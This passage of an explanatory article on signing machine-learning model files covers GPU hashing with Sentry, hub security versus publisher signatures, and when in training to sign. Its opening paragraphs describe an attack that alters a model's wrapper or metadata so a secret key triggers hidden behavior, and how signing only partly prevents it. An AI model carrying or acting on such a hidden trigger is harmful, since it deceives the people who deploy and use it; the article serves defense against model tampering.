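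The attack is less practical than these numbers suggest. It needs a secret key that isn't in the published files, so it wouldn't work on the computer of someone who only downloaded them. But the key is there to keep other people from triggering the hidden behavior, and a less careful attacker could do without it.

Signing the wrapper and metadata too would prevent the attack if the attacker changed them after the publisher had signed, but not if the attacker was the publisher. Many developers also copy wrappers from example projects or online demonstrations. IBM's signature on a model can't cover a wrapper from another source, so the company that builds the application has to sign it. The paper proposes checking the wrapper's digest every time the application runs, which added less than 0.5% to the response time.

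### The cost of hashing

Software has to read the whole model to verify a signature. This takes little time for a single check after a download, and the tests with KServe showed that hashing during the download can add almost no time. The delay matters more for companies that want to check a model every time they load it, in case someone has tampered with the disk.

*Sentry* found that hashing GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that rate, hashing a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes.

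Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor, where the model has to be loaded anyway. An ordinary hash function processes a file from beginning to end, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at once, and then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains. The fastest version hashes the weights in place in the card's memory and needs only 54 MB of extra space for GPT2-XL. A simpler version first copies the weights into one continuous stretch of memory, which takes an extra 8.6 GB.

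The largest speedup over an ordinary processor was 269 times, with the SHA3 hash function. The speedup was smaller with SHA-256, between 1.1 and 30 times on the same graphics card, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. An A100, a data center card, reached 52 times. The smaller figures are more relevant for most users because publishers normally use SHA-256.

Sentry hashes the weights after they are loaded into the graphics card's memory, so it can detect changes made on the disk after the download. The chat template and configuration never enter that memory, so another check has to cover them, or the company has the same gap as with partial signing. Sentry's digest also differs from the ordinary SHA-256 of the files, so a company can't compare it with a Hugging Face pointer or with the file digests in IBM's `model.sig`. The publisher would have to sign a Sentry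 digest too, or the company could compute one after verifying the original files. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA cards, and its tests didn't include any model larger than GPT2-XL.

### Do secure hubs make signing unnecessary?

Someone could reasonably argue that publishers should forget about signatures and let hubs improve their own security. A hub's controls protect everyone who downloads from it, whereas a publisher's signature protects only those who check it. The figures from 2023 support this argument, because almost no one signed voluntarily and most of the signatures on Hugging Face didn't verify.

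A hub could also sign everything itself. Schorlemmer and colleagues point out that this is easier for publishers, but users can't detect changes that happen while the hub is handling the files. This is probably good enough for someone who downloads a small model directly from a well-run hub to try it out.

Securing the hub doesn't protect copies that have left it, which is Kalu and Davis's main reason for keeping signatures. A secure hub also can't verify that it received the right files, so it will store a malicious upload as reliably as a genuine one. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that nothing on an ordinary hub shows that an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to release.

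Signatures only partly solve this problem, because they can't reveal changes made before the publisher signs. Google (2025) sensibly recommends signing during training and verifying at every later step. It goes too far in saying that this "guarantees that each model user can trust the model" if the training systems are secure, since a signature can't show that a model is safe. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after optimizing and packaging the model, so an insider who altered the weights before then would get a valid signature on them. CoSAI suggests signing at the end of training and again at publication, which would show whether the files had changed in between.

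The strongest reason to sign a model is that hubs sometimes get hacked. After the July 2026 intrusion, most Hugging Face users had to rely on the company's statement that their models were intact. A Granite user with a signed model could check theirs in less than a minute by running IBM's command, without trusting anything on the hub.
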